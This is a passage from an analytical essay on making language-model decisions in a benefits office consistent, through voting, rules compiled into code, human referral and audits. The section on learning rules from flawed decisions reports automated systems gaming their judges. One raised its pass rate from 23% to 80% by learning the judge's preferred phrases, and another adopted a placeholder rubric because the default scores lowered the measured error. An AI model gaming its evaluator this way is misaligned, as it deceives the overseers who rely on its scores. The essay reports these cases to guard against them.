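Temperature zero doesn't reliably remove the visible variation either. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, setting the temperature to zero cut the share of runs that differed from the majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Ayyagari's main judge changed few verdicts overall at temperature zero, but Ayyagari measured a flip rate of about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed. According to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Google describes its models' outputs as mostly deterministic at this setting, and Anthropic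 recommends sampling several times to check consistency.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds that testing a model on one fixed output per case underestimates risk because it misses rare harmful outputs. An office that uses temperature zero for live decisions might never see such an output on the exact text it tested, but a letter that differs slightly from that text could still trigger one. The office should therefore run its test claims several times with sampling on before choosing a temperature setting.

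### When an ensemble is worth the cost

Short automated judgments are cheap. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Jev's 5,003 verdicts cost $0.063 in total, and the three language models in the main comparison cost roughly 0.04 to 0.4 cents per verdict. A disability file is much longer, so suppose each run costs the benefits office 10 cents. Running every claim once would then cost $1,000 a month.

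A vote of three needs a third run only when the first two disagree. At a rerun disagreement rate of 4%, claims average 2.04 runs each, which adds $1,040 a month. If the 4% comes from a 2% risk of a stray verdict on every claim, the office pays less than $6 for each stray verdict avoided. It gains nothing for the money if the disagreement comes from 800 claims whose verdicts are effectively coin tosses.

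The office can test whether a vote would improve accuracy by running the model twice on past claims whose right verdicts it knows. Liu (2026) proves in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* that a vote of three must help if pairs with exactly one right verdict are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong ones. Suppose that out of 1,000 claims, both verdicts are right on 870, only one is right on 100, and both are wrong on 30. Single-run accuracy is 92%, and because 100 is more than twice 30, a vote of three must raise it to between 93% and 96.5%. The 800 coin-toss claims would fail this test, since only one verdict would be right on half of them, which is no more than twice the quarter on which both would be wrong. Failing the test doesn't prove that voting is useless. A small sample could also pass by luck, so the office should test enough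 claims to leave a clear margin.

A panel of different models costs more to set up, because the office has to test and monitor each one. If the office has enough claims with known verdicts to identify its best model, it should compare the panel with that model, because a panel that only beats its average member isn't worth paying for. If the office can't tell which model is best, a panel protects it from choosing the worst, but the models may all be wrong about chronic pain.

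## Turning model judgment into rubrics, rules or code

A clearer rule might settle the benefits office's 800 coin-toss claims, which a vote can't. Suppose the law gives the benefit to anyone whose condition "substantially limits" their ability to work, and the model is equally likely to grant or deny a claim from someone who can sit for 25 minutes at a time. If the office decides that anything under 30 minutes is a substantial limit, such claims will get the same verdict every time, as long as the model reads the number correctly. Compiling a decision means working out rules like this in advance, so that the verdict depends less on what a model happens to write on a given run.

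### From free judgment to code

An office can compile a decision a little or a lot:

| Design | What the office fixes in advance | What the model decides on each claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free judgment | The instructions | Everything else |
| Rubric and decision table | The criteria, and the verdict for each combination of answers | Whether the claim meets each criterion |
| Fact sheet and code | The criteria, thresholds and verdicts | What the documents say |
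| Code alone | Everything | Nothing |

With a rubric, the model might answer "Is this person's ability to sit substantially limited?", and the decision table turns its answers to several such questions into a verdict. With a fact sheet, the model reports only that the person can sit for 25 minutes, and code compares that number with 30. Here the model mostly just reads, but reading can still take judgment, as when a doctor writes "sitting tolerance poor".

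Code can run without the model if the facts arrive in a form a program can use, such as a number in a box on a medical form. The doctor who fills in the box then makes the judgment. Ahuja (2026), in *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, recommends a similar division of labour for investment banks: "predict with the LLM, calculate with code, decide with the human".

### A claim worked through

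To draft its rules, the office gives a model 2,000 past claims on which two caseworkers independently agreed, and asks what separates the grants from the refusals. The model proposes a 30-minute limit because caseworkers granted most claims from people who could sit for 20 minutes and refused most from people who could sit for 45. Those decisions don't settle whether the line should be 25, 30 or 40 minutes, so the officials who approve the rules have to choose and give a reason. They approve this table:

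| Sits for less than 30 minutes | Limit will last a year | Medical report under six months old | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Grant |
| No | Yes or no | Yes | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Yes or no | Yes or no | No | Ask for a new report |

If a recent report leaves a question unanswered, a caseworker takes the claim.

A new claimant writes that she "can't sit more than 20 min". Her doctor gave the same figure in a report three months ago and expected no improvement for two years. The model enters the three facts and copies the sentence that supports each one, and the code grants the claim. If the code had refused it, the letter could have stated which fact counted against her, and she could have corrected it.

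The verdict can still vary if the model reads the same facts differently from run to run. Suppose it gets each of the three answers wrong 1% of the time, at random. A claimant who qualifies needs all three to be right, which happens in 97% of runs (0.99³), so two runs would disagree 5.8% of the time. That is worse than the office's present average of 4%. A majority vote can remove most of these random misreadings. If the model read each fact three times and the code used the majority answer, disagreement would fall to about 0.18%, just inside the office's 0.2% limit. Voting would help much less with a phrase like "about half an hour on a good day", which the model may take to mean 30 minutes on one run and less on the next.

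### Copying clinicians

Psychologists were turning human judgment into formulas long before language models existed. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) studied 29 clinical psychologists who had each read 861 patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality test and rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, each patient seemed. For each clinician, he calculated the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that clinician's ratings. The resulting formula used no information about the patients' actual diagnoses, yet for 25 of the 29 clinicians, it predicted the diagnoses better than the clinician did. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the clinicians.

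Goldberg explains how a copy can beat the original with this equation:

*r* = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Here *r* is the correlation between a clinician's ratings and the diagnoses. *R*ₑ measures how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnoses, *R*ₛ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the clinician's ratings, and *G* is the correlation between those two sums. *C* is the correlation between the parts of the diagnoses and ratings that the sums leave unexplained, so it captures any skill the clinician has beyond weighting and adding the scores.

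For the average clinician, the first term was 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or 0.24, and the second was about 0.05. A formula applies its own weights perfectly, so *R*ₛ is 1 and the second term is zero, which leaves 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Removing the clinicians' inconsistency therefore added about 0.07, more than the 0.05 lost by leaving out their subtler judgments.

A more consistent judge has less to gain from such a copy. If *R*ₛ had been 0.97 instead of 0.77, the formula would have gained 0.01 from perfect consistency and lost 0.02 by missing the judge's subtler skill. So an office whose model already agrees with itself on 96% of claims should not expect compilation to improve accuracy.

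Nine years later, the psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, questioned whether the clinicians' weights mattered at all. He and a colleague had replaced them with random weights, keeping only the direction in which each score should count. They also tried equal weights. Across five sets of predictions, the average correlations with the right answers were:

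| Prediction | Judges | Formulas copying the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to shapes | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

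Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing which information to look for and at coding it, but bad at combining it. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the features they had coded did predict it. The benefits office should therefore put its effort into choosing the questions and reading the documents accurately, and keep the formula simple.

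*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 35 studies and found that formulas copying judges did better than the judges overall, especially where researchers could check the predictions against an objective outcome. But the results varied widely, and the formulas sometimes did worse. When managers predicted which life-insurance salesmen would succeed, for example, the formulas' correlation with the outcome was 0.08 lower than the managers'.

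### Rules and standards

Lawmakers face the same choice when they decide between a speed limit and a law against dangerous driving. *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) explains that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. Rules therefore suit decisions that recur often. If writing and approving the sitting rule took $40,000 of staff time and saved 50 cents on each claim, an office with 10,000 claims a month would recover the cost in eight months, while one with 100 claims a month would need about 67 years.

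Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from whether officials settle its content before or after people act. A simple rule can cover people it shouldn't and miss people it should. The 30-minute sitting limit, for example, misses a claimant who can sit for an hour but has frequent seizures.

Language models make rules easier to draft and standards easier to apply, so they aren't clearly a reason to prefer either. People still have to approve each rule, and claimants still can't tell from a vague standard whether a claim is worth making.

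### Programs that replace the judge

Researchers have recently had language models write programs that replace the models as judges. In *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025) had GPT-4o write 52 short programs that scored chatbot answers on qualities such as relevance and readability. They combined the programs' votes to choose the better of two answers. When they swapped the order of the answers or added irrelevant features such as fancy formatting, the combined verdict stayed the same 64% of the time, compared with 48% for the language model Qwen2.5-14B.

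Each program scored the two answers separately, so swapping their order should have made no difference, but it changed 14% of the verdicts. Ties probably caused this, because a program that gave both answers the same score always voted for the second. Code that contains an unnoticed arbitrary choice like this will repeat it every time.

The programs were also less accurate. Small models trained on the programs' verdicts matched held-out judgments 73% and 63% of the time on two datasets, compared with 83% and 74% for models trained on language models' verdicts.

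In a follow-up, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, let each program abstain when two scores were close. Their results give a measured comparison of both accuracy and stability:

| | Programs | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 78.1% | 85.7% (GPT-5) |
| Flip rate when the answers swap places | 0% | 40% to 94% |
| Flip rate when one answer gains formatting | 23.1% | 2% to 20% |
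| Flip rate when one answer gains unsupported references | 20.3% | 2% to 27% |

The flip rates for language models come from nine small models, so the table doesn't show how much stability an office would gain by replacing GPT-5. Compilation eliminated the effect of order, but it made verdicts more sensitive to formatting than any of the nine models' verdicts. Some programs gave extra points for bullets and numbered lists. When a coding agent deleted those bonuses, the flip rate for formatting fell to 13.7%, although the formatted answer then won slightly more often than before.

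*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) describes a design closer to the office's decision table. Its programs grade how well a passage answers a search query, such as when the Salvation Army was founded. Each program answers four yes-or-no questions, including whether the passage is about the Salvation Army and whether it gives the exact answer. A fixed formula turns the answers into a grade from 0 to 3. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote three programs for each query. The researchers averaged the three grades and rounded down because single programs tended to grade too high.

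On three collections of search results, the programs agreed with human assessors about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did. Writing them cost 17 to 49 cents per query, and running them needed no model. But the researchers had used two of those collections to develop the method and the third to pilot it, so these results are weaker evidence than results on new collections would be. When the researchers added a few human grades for each query, the programs beat or came close to language models that had the same grades.

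These programs work largely by matching words. A program that recognises "can't sit more than 20 min" might miss "unable to remain seated for longer than twenty minutes". So for letters that claimants write themselves, the office is better off using a model to extract the facts and code to apply the rule.

### Which criteria code can check

Code can check whether a company has kept its records for 24 months, but not whether a disclosure is "adequate". *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether language models can tell these two kinds of criteria apart. Four models classified 832 criteria and agreed almost perfectly on the obvious ones, with a kappa of at least 0.92. On the 231 criteria from the EU AI Act and American financial guidance, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. GPT-4o classified 41 of these as checkable by code, while Llama 3.1 70B classified 145 that way. Rewording borderline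 criteria without changing their meaning changed 44% of GPT-4o's answers and 33% of Claude Opus's.

Giving a matter of judgment to code is more dangerous than giving a simple check to a model, which only wastes money. For example, if a firm must disclose "material" conflicts of interest, a program might approve every disclosure that mentions any conflict. On the rules for an AI agent that handled credit, all four models leaned towards giving matters of judgment to code. One rule concerned a field recording customers' consent, which looked easy to check, but the agent filled in that field itself.

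More detailed instructions made the models agree more often but did not make them reliable. On 71 criteria that the models had previously disputed, their new consensus was right 57.7% of the time, up from 49.3% for the earlier majority. Calling all 71 checkable would have been right 74.6% of the time. These accuracy figures are rough because a language model supplied most of the reference answers, but the disagreement between the models doesn't depend on those answers.

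Rhodes proposes accepting a check only if it passes tests that don't rely on a model's opinion. The check must use facts that the agent can't alter, and its result must change when a relevant fact changes but not when the record is merely reworded. On the credit rules, 85.0% of the criteria that passed these tests were truly checkable, hardly better than the 82.9% for criteria on which all four models agreed. The tests also passed far fewer criteria than the models agreed on.

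Extracting the facts again doesn't solve the problem either. When Rhodes had a model extract the same facts five times, it often gave the same answer every time, even on matters of judgment such as whether an agent had given "restructuring advice". So a fact sheet that never changes may still contain judgments that look like facts.

The benefits office has an easier task than Rhodes's systems, which must sort a constant stream of new rules without human help. The office has a few dozen criteria, which its caseworkers can sort by hand.

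### Learning rules from flawed decisions

A model that drafts criteria from past decisions can also learn their mistakes. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running systems in which one model rewrote another's instructions to improve its score. A software bug had marked a contract without the required tax clauses as compliant, so the system treated the correct objection as an error and deleted the tax rules from the instructions. Goldberg likewise warns that a formula copies any misconception its judges share. If the office's caseworkers have often wrongly refused people with chronic pain, the draft criteria may turn that habit into a rule. Officials should therefore check the criteria against the law as well as against past decisions.

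In another of Wahi's cases, a model replaced an entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge's answers became unreadable, so the software gave every item a default score of 3. Because 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell and the system adopted the broken rubric. Wahi's remedy is to let a model advise but let mechanical checks overrule it. In the benefits office, the code should reject a fact sheet with a missing or impossible value instead of filling in a default. But such checks can't determine whether an explanation in unexpected words is as good as the expected one.

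Wahi also argues that fixing the order of a model's output works better than rewriting its rubric. With the original rubric, the judge matched the reference score on 46.3% of 54 software folders. Four rewrites failed to raise that share, which ended at 42.6%, but asking for reasons before the score raised it to 51.9%. The evidence is weak, because 51.9% is only three more matches than the original rubric achieved, and a model had produced most of the reference scores. Asking for reasons first may also make verdicts less stable, since Yorke found that they changed more between reruns when the model reasoned before answering.

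### Objections to compiling

A mistaken rule, like a model's fixed leaning, harms everyone it covers. But an office that kept its fact sheets could change the limit from 30 minutes to 40 and find out in seconds which of last year's 120,000 claims would have come out differently. If the model had judged freely, it would have to read every file again. The fact sheets help only with facts that somebody thought to record, so if the rules ignored fatigue, the office would have to go back to the letters to check for it.

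Another objection is that rules force unforeseen cases into the wrong category, as with the claimant who has seizures. *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, describes the same problem in grading, where detailed rubrics bring an AI's grades closer to the professor's but leave less room for judgment on creative or unexpected answers. The office could let the model answer "none of these questions fits" and pass the claim to a caseworker. But language models tend to apply the law more literally than judges do, so the office can't count on the model to flag every claim that doesn't fit.

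How a program handles missing evidence also matters. Agichtein and colleagues told their programs to answer "yes" only on explicit evidence. That is reasonable for search results, but in a benefits office the same rule would deny benefits to someone whose doctor left out a relevant sentence.

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, object that a model may apply just one of a term's several legitimate meanings and make a value choice look neutral. They cite an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT to screen its library for books depicting "sex acts". Once other people reuse the model's interpretation, the alternatives may go unnoticed. Power also moves from publicly accountable officials to the companies that build the model.

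The 30-minute limit is a value choice of this kind. Writing it down at least makes it easier to find and dispute than if the model applied the same preference in its own free judgment. But that advantage is lost if officials approve a fluent draft without noticing the choice. The office could ask the model for several interpretations of "substantially limits" and for the past claims whose outcomes would differ between them, so that officials can see who would be refused under each one.

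Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that vague language can help people with different aims cooperate, and that forcing them to choose one precise objective can break up the coalition. Sometimes precision instead helps people agree, as in a dispute Dawes recounts over which bullets the Denver police should use. Researchers asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, had ballistics experts rate each bullet on those aims, and gave the aims equal weight. They found a bullet that was more effective than the existing one and less likely to cause injury, and all sides accepted it.

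Code is also hard for most people to read. Guintchev and colleagues point out that programmers must settle ambiguities that legislators left open. EU transport law defines "driving time", but the term still causes problems for the devices that record drivers' hours. The office should publish its decision table in plain language and test that the code gives the same results.

Publishing the table tells honest claimants what evidence to send, but it also makes the table easier to game, because a claimant who can sit for 40 minutes now knows to write 20. Keeping it secret offers limited protection. One of Wahi's systems learned by trial and error which phrases a judge preferred, and raised its pass rate from 23% to 80% without getting better at finding defects. It is safer to rely on facts that claimants can't write themselves, such as a doctor's measurements.

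### When to compile, and how to reopen the rules

Before turning a decision into rules, the office can give some caseworkers only the fact sheets for 300 past claims and give others the full files. If the two groups disagree with each other more often than caseworkers who read the same full file, the sheets are missing something important. The office should then compare the rules with the model's free judgment on claims that weren't used to draft the rules. Wahi reports a judge that matched the reference scores on 80% of the 15 examples used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set. The comparison should cover accuracy and flip rates for each important group. If the rules are steadier overall but wrong more often about chronic pain, the office should not apply them to those claims.

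Parking appeals are easy to turn into rules, because the time on a ticket and the expiry date of a permit settle many of them. In emergency triage, a rule can mark any patient with dangerously low blood pressure as urgent, but no list of measurements covers everything a nurse might notice. The hospital should therefore let its rules raise a patient's urgency but never lower it. A military commander can turn absolute prohibitions into rules, such as a list of hospitals that nobody may attack. But an accountable person should judge whether the likely civilian deaths are excessive for the military gain, and a numerical threshold would only hide that judgment.

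Kieffaber et al. (2025), in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, argue that a judge's highest aim is "amendable consistency". They built a legal classifier called Arbitrus and report that it gave the same verdict for every rewording in a small test. The test doesn't show that the verdicts were right, so the possibility of amendment matters.

The benefits office could give each rule a named owner and have it expire after a year unless officials renewed it. If a rule expired, caseworkers would go back to deciding the claims it covered. Claimants and staff could challenge any line of the table, and officials would review a line early if five appeals against it succeeded. Before changing a line, officials would run the new version on the stored fact sheets and read a sample of the claims whose verdicts changed. The office should then reopen any claim that the old rule wrongly refused,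 without taking money back from people it had paid in good faith.

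## Deciding which cases go to a human reviewer

The benefits office can give its 800 coin-toss claims to caseworkers until it has a clearer rule for them, but it first has to find them among the month's 10,000 claims.

### Which claims to refer

A split vote across repeated runs is the most direct sign that a case should go to a human reviewer. Rerunning the same text can't reveal effects of wording or order, so the office should spread its runs over several wordings and orders, which requires no extra runs. If the model grants a claim only when the doctor's letter comes first, the vote on that claim would then split too.

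Claims near a cut-off may need human review even when every run agrees. Under the 30-minute rule, someone who can sit for 29 minutes always qualifies and someone who can sit for 31 never does, but no doctor can measure sitting tolerance that precisely. The office could refer everyone assessed at between 25 and 35 minutes. It should also refer some claims regardless of the runs' results, such as those where a refusal would probably lead to someone losing their home.

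A model's stated confidence is a weaker signal. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) paired 23 expert quiz players with 16 AI agents. When a player and an AI disagreed, the AI's reported confidence was little better than chance as a guide.

### When a review is worth its cost

Chow's rule, from 1970, is to refer a case when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of a review. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two possible verdicts. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is valid, and let a review cost a fraction *c* of what an error costs. Granting the claim is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and refusing it is wrong with probability *p*, so the office should:

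- grant if *p* > 1 − *c*
- refuse if *p* < *c*
- refer the claim otherwise

If a review costs a fifth as much as an error, the office decides automatically only when *p* is above 80% or below 20%. It doesn't need to know whether *p* is 88% or 96%, because it would grant the claim either way.

The share of runs that grant a claim is a poor substitute for *p*, because a model might refuse a valid chronic-pain claim on all ten runs. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the probabilities are only estimates. The office should therefore use past claims with known correct verdicts to count how often the model was wrong at each vote split, separately for each important group.

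The rule also counts a review only as a cost, as if reviewers were always right. If they make mistakes too, a review is worthwhile only when:

(model's error rate − reviewer's error rate) × cost of an error > cost of a review

Suppose a review costs $40. On claims where the model's verdict is effectively a coin toss, the model is wrong half the time. If caseworkers are wrong on 30% of those claims, every five reviews prevent one error on average, so review is worth paying for when an error costs more than $200. On claims where the model and the caseworkers are each wrong 10% of the time, review doesn't reduce the error rate, so it isn't worth paying for however much an error costs.

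High stakes therefore justify a more thorough review than a second opinion alone. If an error would do $100,000 of harm, an extra day of investigation costing $320 is worthwhile even if it lowers the risk of error by only a third of a percentage point.

### Running every claim ten times

Suppose the office runs each claim ten times and refers it unless at least nine runs agree. Ten coin tosses have 1,024 equally likely outcomes. All ten tosses match in 2 of these, and exactly one differs in another 20, so a coin-toss claim is not referred in 22 of 1,024 cases, or about 2% of the time. The office therefore refers about 783 of the 800 coin-toss claims and misses about 17, which is within the 40 that its 0.2% stability limit allows.

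Requiring all ten runs to agree would let only one or two through, but a single stray verdict would then be enough to refer a claim. If every claim had a 2% chance of a stray verdict on each run, this rule would refer about 1,830 claims a month, compared with about 160 under the nine-of-ten rule. However, the nine-of-ten rule would often miss claims that are only mildly split. A claim that the model grants on 90% of runs would escape referral 74% of the time.

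Reviewing 783 claims costs about $31,300 a month and takes about five full-time caseworkers. The nine extra runs per claim, at 10 cents per run, add $9,000. If the caseworkers are wrong on 30% of the referred claims, they make about 235 errors where the model would have made 392. The office pays about $257 for each error it avoids.

Referral does much less to remove luck. Two caseworkers who are each independently right 70% of the time disagree on 42% of claims (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). About 329 of the 783 claimants would have got the opposite verdict from a different caseworker, compared with 392 from another run of the model.

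### Abstaining on real data

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested a similar rule on conventional prediction models. They trained 101 models in the same way on different random samples of the same data. For each person, they calculated self-consistency, the chance that two of the models agree, which is 1 minus the pairwise disagreement used earlier for repeated runs. They withheld any prediction with a self-consistency below 0.75, so at least 87 of the 101 models had to agree. With ten runs, a 9–1 split scores 0.80 and an 8–2 split scores 0.64, so the same threshold produces the benefits office's nine-of-ten rule.

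On US census records, a typical single model was wrong 17% of the time. The combined models were wrong on 8% of the cases they kept, and the error rate on the cases they withheld was close to 40%. The rule for withholding cases therefore found many of the hard ones. But on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, nearly a quarter of predictions were effectively random, and the rule would have withheld almost half of all predictions.

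Cooper and colleagues reduced the number of withheld cases by making each of the 101 votes the majority verdict of many models. On the census records, this raised the error rate on the kept cases from 8% to 14%. The benefits office would face the same trade-off if it took majority votes first and then looked for splits among them, because some hard claims would look settled.

The rule also withheld more predictions about men than about women in the census records, though such gaps were uncommon in the other datasets. Cooper and colleagues think uneven referral is arguably better than giving one group less accurate and more arbitrary predictions. I agree, as long as referral doesn't mean a much longer wait.

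Comparing several equally good models would also reveal verdicts that depend on accidents of training, but it might give the caseworkers more disputed claims than they can handle. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found less disagreement than one might fear. It examined RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. Singh and Castillo used records of about 17,500 releases to build 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy.

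If *r* of *K* models are wrong about a person, *r*(*K* − *r*) pairs of models disagree about that person. Total disagreement is greatest when the models' errors are spread as evenly as possible across people. For 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of people, roughly the error rate of such models on the test data, average agreement between pairs could be as low as 54%. The actual average was 91%, and all 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of people. Most of the disputed cases were close to the cut-off.

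Agreement was high because the models largely made the same mistakes. If about half their verdicts were wrong for the 30% of people they disagreed on, they must all have been wrong about roughly another 20% of everyone, and flagging split votes would have missed those cases. Singh and Castillo had also restricted the models so that, for example, progress in rehabilitation could never raise a risk score. Less restricted models may disagree more, as they did on COMPAS.

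### Whether reviewers do better

The cases a model finds hard are often hard for people too. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used photographs, some containing animals, from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Their system referred only 1% of the photographs to people, which would reduce human work from about 302 hours a month to three at most. They showed 198 people 80 of the referred photographs, chosen so that the model was right about half of them. Without information from the AI, people were right 58.4% of the time. They did better on photographs the model had classified correctly, but no better than guessing on those it had got wrong, where human review was most needed.

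When people were shown the model's prediction, their accuracy on the photographs it had got wrong fell to 41.9%. People also followed the model more when they were unsure, as caseworkers often will be with referred claims. Overall accuracy was highest, at 61.9%, when people were told that the AI had referred the photograph but were not shown its prediction.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays, sometimes with predictions from an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was confident but worsened them when it was uncertain, which is when an office would refer a case to a human reviewer. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the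 same X-ray. Giving them the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not seen, did improve their diagnoses. A caseworker may likewise add most by phoning the claimant or the doctor for a fact that the file lacks.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as over-relying on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information, and says it varies with the task, the interface and people's accountability. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, and many of the positive results came from online workers with little reason to check the AI carefully. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that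 one group switched to wrong AI advice at a rate of 9.0% and the other at 3.9%. The quiz experts ignored correct suggestions (3.9% of opportunities) more often than they followed misleading ones (1.7%).

Expertise is not a reliable protection, however. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 hospital clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute breathing failure. An AI gave separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. For some clinicians, it withheld its doubtful predictions and displayed a message that it deferred to them. On the conditions where the AI was usually wrong, the results were:

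| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the bad predictions stopped the overtreatment but not the missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, despite instructions to the contrary. In the benefits office, a fact sheet with two criteria filled in and the third left blank could similarly lead caseworkers to assume that the claimant fails the third. The office should therefore hide all of the model's answers when it refers a claim.

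Reviewers may also add less as models improve. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had people and GPT-4o check whether statements were true. The best arrangement automated the cases on which the AI was confident and gave people the rest. Showing people the AI's assessment barely helped. In an August 2026 revision, they estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, people would still handle a substantial though much smaller share of cases, but combined accuracy would be only negligibly better than under full automation. The benefits office should therefore check after every change of model that its caseworkers still do better than the model on the claims it refers to them.

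Reviewers can't correct errors in claims they never see. If the model wrongly refuses 300 chronic-pain claims on every run, the office will refer none of them under the nine-of-ten rule. To discover the problem, the office needs to check a random sample of the claims it did not refer. It can then refer every refusal that involves chronic pain.

### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is blind review, in which a caseworker decides the claim without seeing the model's verdicts or reasons. Because the caseworker may miss a document that the model detected, the office could let caseworkers read the model's arguments for both sides after recording their own verdict, but it shouldn't expect many to change their minds. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found that people who disagreed with correct AI advice adopted it only 34% of the time.

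Berger and colleagues propose having a person and an AI decide separately, with a second person deciding when they disagree. They tested this by recombining more than 41,000 recorded human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The method was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice, and needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. The second person chose the AI's answer 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected it only 47% of the time when it was wrong. People who received AI advice rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. The method was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

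A model that is right only half the time makes a useless voter. If each person is right with probability *h* and the model with probability *m*, all independently, the method's accuracy is:

*hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*mh*

The terms cover the cases where the person and the model are both right, where only the person is right and the tie-breaker agrees, and where only the model is right and the tie-breaker agrees. When *m* is one half, the expression equals *h*, the accuracy of one person working alone. For claims on which the model does no better than a coin toss, the office should therefore get its second opinion from another caseworker.

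A third remedy is a stated default in favour of the person affected. Singh and Castillo tried labelling a prisoner low-risk if any of the 78 models did. On the test data, this wrongly labelled 27.8% of the people who did not reoffend as high-risk, compared with 43.0% for their ordinary scoring models. But it also wrongly labelled 31.1% of those who did reoffend as low-risk, up from 17.0%. They defend the default by the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant, and limit their argument to punitive decisions. The default worked well partly because most released prisoners do not reoffend.

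We can compare these remedies on the 783 referred claims. Suppose half of the claims are valid and each caseworker is independently right 70% of the time. A wrong refusal does $10,000 of harm and a wrong grant $4,000. The last column adds this harm to the cost of the reviews:

| Who decides | Wrong refusals | Wrong grants | Cost of reviews | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One run of the model | 196 | 196 | $0 | $2.74 million |
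| One caseworker, blind | 117 | 117 | $31,300 | $1.68 million |
| One caseworker and the model, with a second caseworker breaking ties | 117 | 117 | $47,000 | $1.69 million |
| Two caseworkers, with a third breaking ties | 85 | 85 | $75,800 | $1.26 million |
| Two caseworkers, who must both refuse | 35 | 200 | $47,000 | $1.20 million |
| Nobody: the office grants every split claim | 0 | 392 | $0 | $1.57 million |

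Requiring two refusals does the least harm here because a second caseworker reads only the claims that the first would refuse, and the claimant wins if the two disagree. If both kinds of error did equal harm, the panel of up to three would be the better choice. Real caseworkers will make some of the same mistakes because they read the same ambiguous letters, so a second reader will help less than the table suggests. The office should check how much a second reader helps on past claims before paying for one.

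A one-hour review would cost as much as a $40 parking fine, so the city could cancel the fine whenever the model's runs give different verdicts. It would have to watch for companies that learn to write appeals that produce split verdicts, and send those companies' appeals to a human reviewer.

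## Auditing a system in use with paired inputs

A paired-input audit submits two versions of a claim that differ only in a feature that should not matter and compares the verdicts. The office can use it to find cases that referring split claims to caseworkers would miss, such as a woman whose claim the model refuses on every run but would grant to a man with the same file.

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used this idea to test employers in an experiment published in 2004, sending out CVs that differed only in the applicant's name. CVs with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with African American names, according to *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025). An employer who received the same CV twice would probably notice, so experiments like this compare average callback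 rates and can't identify who lost an interview because of a name. An auditor can run a language model on both versions of a file without the first run affecting the second, and so can see which verdicts change.

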